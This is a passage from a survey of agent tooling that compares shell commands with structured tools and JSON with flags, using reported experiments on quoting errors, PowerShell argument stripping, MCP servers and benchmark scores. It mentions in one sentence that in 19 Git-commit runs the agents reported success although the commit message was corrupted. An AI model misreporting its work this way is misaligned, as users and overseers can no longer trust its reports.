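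Three Qwen models solved between 6 and 26 fewer problems when they had to write shell commands, while the fourth model, Hermes-3, did equally well both ways. Because the shell received every command unchanged, the losses must come from what the models wrote. These losses may not all be quoting mistakes, since writing a command involves more than quoting its values. The models are far from the strongest available, and models that rarely misquote would have less to gain from structured tools.

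The software that starts a shell on Windows did much more damage. When the harness placed the model's command after `powershell.exe -Command`, PowerShell removed quotation marks from the command before running it, as in the second-parser experiments. In one test, 13 models had to commit a change in Git with a message containing quotation marks. Every model wrote a correct command, but only 1 of 39 runs recorded the intended message. In 19 runs, the model reported success anyway. The agents also had a file-writing tool, which could have kept the message out of the command.

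Yang and colleagues also tested tools without a model. They sent 20 texts containing quotation marks, backslashes, line breaks and other special characters through servers that use the Model Context Protocol. The table shows how many servers altered at least one text. Some servers did not run on both systems.

| What the server does with the data | Altered a text on Windows | Altered a text on Linux |
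|---|---|---|
| Passes it to a shell as one string | 4 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| Passes it to a program as an argument vector or a file | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Passes it to Git as a commit message | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Passes it to the server's own service as JSON values | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The three Git servers show that a dedicated commit tool can deliver a message reliably. But receiving data as JSON values doesn't fully protect it. For example, Yang and colleagues describe one server that changed backslashes in web addresses to slashes and another that mishandled a file name with a colon on Windows. Both servers reported success despite these errors.

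### Separate flags or one JSON argument

Developers who build command-line programs for agents disagree about whether a program should receive complicated data through separate flags, such as `--name` and `--port`, or as a single JSON argument. Poehnelt prefers JSON partly because flags form a flat list and can't easily express nested data, such as a spreadsheet whose sheets have their own settings. He gives no measurements to support this preference, and he would still keep flags for people by offering both methods in the same program.

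Microsoft's *Don’t rewrite your CLI for agents* (2026) reports a test of this advice. The researchers invented a program, `podctl`, so no model could have seen it before. The program sets up online services. One version accepted only flags, and the other accepted only JSON. The task was to set up two connected services with more than 30 values. Five models made five attempts with each version on Windows, using GitHub Copilot Chat as the harness.

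| Model | Correct with flags | Correct with JSON | Cost with flags | Cost with JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | $0.08 | $0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | $0.05 | $0.47 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | $0.05 | $0.54 |
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | $0.01 | $0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | $0.03 | $0.23 |

All five failures occurred with JSON and none with flags. If the choice made no difference, that would happen only about 2% of the time. Five attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate for either model, and the single task didn't test flags on more deeply nested data. But repeating `--service-name` was enough to separate the two services, and even the smallest models used it correctly. This is evidence against Poehnelt's claim that flags are inadequate, at least for data of this size.

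JSON cost 4 to 11 times as much, mostly because the agents had to retry. They produced valid JSON but struggled to get it through the shell. In its three failed runs, Haiku 4.5 had the right JSON but failed to deliver it, whether by encoding it or piping it from a file.

Much of the difference comes from the shell. When Microsoft repeated the test with Sonnet 4.6 on a Mac, where the agent used Bash, JSON cost 1.5 times as much as flags, compared with 9 times on PowerShell. Flags cost $0.07 on the Mac, so the JSON version must have cost about $0.10.

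Yang and colleagues identify a likely reason. Windows PowerShell 5.1, the version built into Windows, can strip the double quotation marks from an argument when it starts another program. A model might correctly quote a small piece of JSON:

```powershell
podctl create --json '{"name":"auth"}'
```

The program would then receive `{name:auth}`, which isn't valid JSON. The agent would see a JSON error even though the JSON it wrote was valid. Microsoft does not state which version of PowerShell it used, so this may not account for all the failures. A program that also accepted JSON from a file would avoid the problem.

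The test is weak evidence for Microsoft's conclusion that flags work reliably across shells. None of the values in the published flag command contains a space, an apostrophe or a backtick, whereas JSON needs double quotation marks, which have a special meaning in shells, around every name and every piece of text. Flags don't protect values that contain special characters, as the Git message passed with `-m` showed.

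The test also leaves out Poehnelt's other proposal, to let agents call the program as a typed tool without a shell. Microsoft's JSON always passed through a shell, so its failures are weak evidence about JSON in a tool call. The direct-argument results from Yang and colleagues are closer to that case and support Poehnelt's proposal.

### Failed calls and unfinished work

On workplace tasks, agents also have fewer visible errors with some structured tools than with the terminal, but they use the two for different jobs. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment banking tasks, found that 11.0% of terminal commands produced an error, compared with 0.3% of calls to file tools. A terminal command may run an entire analysis, while a file tool may only open a document, so the comparison doesn't show that the same job would fail less often with a structured tool. Agents recovered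 from most of these errors within the same run.

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the same tasks with either a set of typed tools or only a Bash shell. The tasks came from TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software company, and APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law.

| Benchmark | Model | Score with typed tools | Score with Bash |
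|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.9% | 69.4% |
| TheAgentCompany | GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 67.1% |
| APEX-Agents | Claude Opus 4.8 | 41.1% | 48.5% |
| APEX-Agents | GPT-5.5 | 39.8% | 44.6% |

Bash did better than typed tools even though its calls reported success about as often. The rates on TheAgentCompany were 92.1% for Bash calls and 93.3% for typed calls, and they were also nearly equal on APEX-Agents. Mak and colleagues suggest that the shell's flexibility helps most with programming and with work that crosses several applications. Part of the gap on TheAgentCompany may also be due to the particular typed tools, because the benchmark had none for models and the researchers had to design all 60 themselves.

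These scores don't measure injection bugs. A Bash call that saved a note with a timestamp in it would count as successful, and it would lower the task score only if the grading checked that note. An agent with Bash could therefore finish more tasks and still damage more text. When Mak and colleagues gave agents both Bash and the typed tools, the agents scored no better than with Bash alone, but not clearly worse. Adding typed tools to protect particular data therefore seems to do little harm to task performance, although the study did not check whether the data arrived intact.
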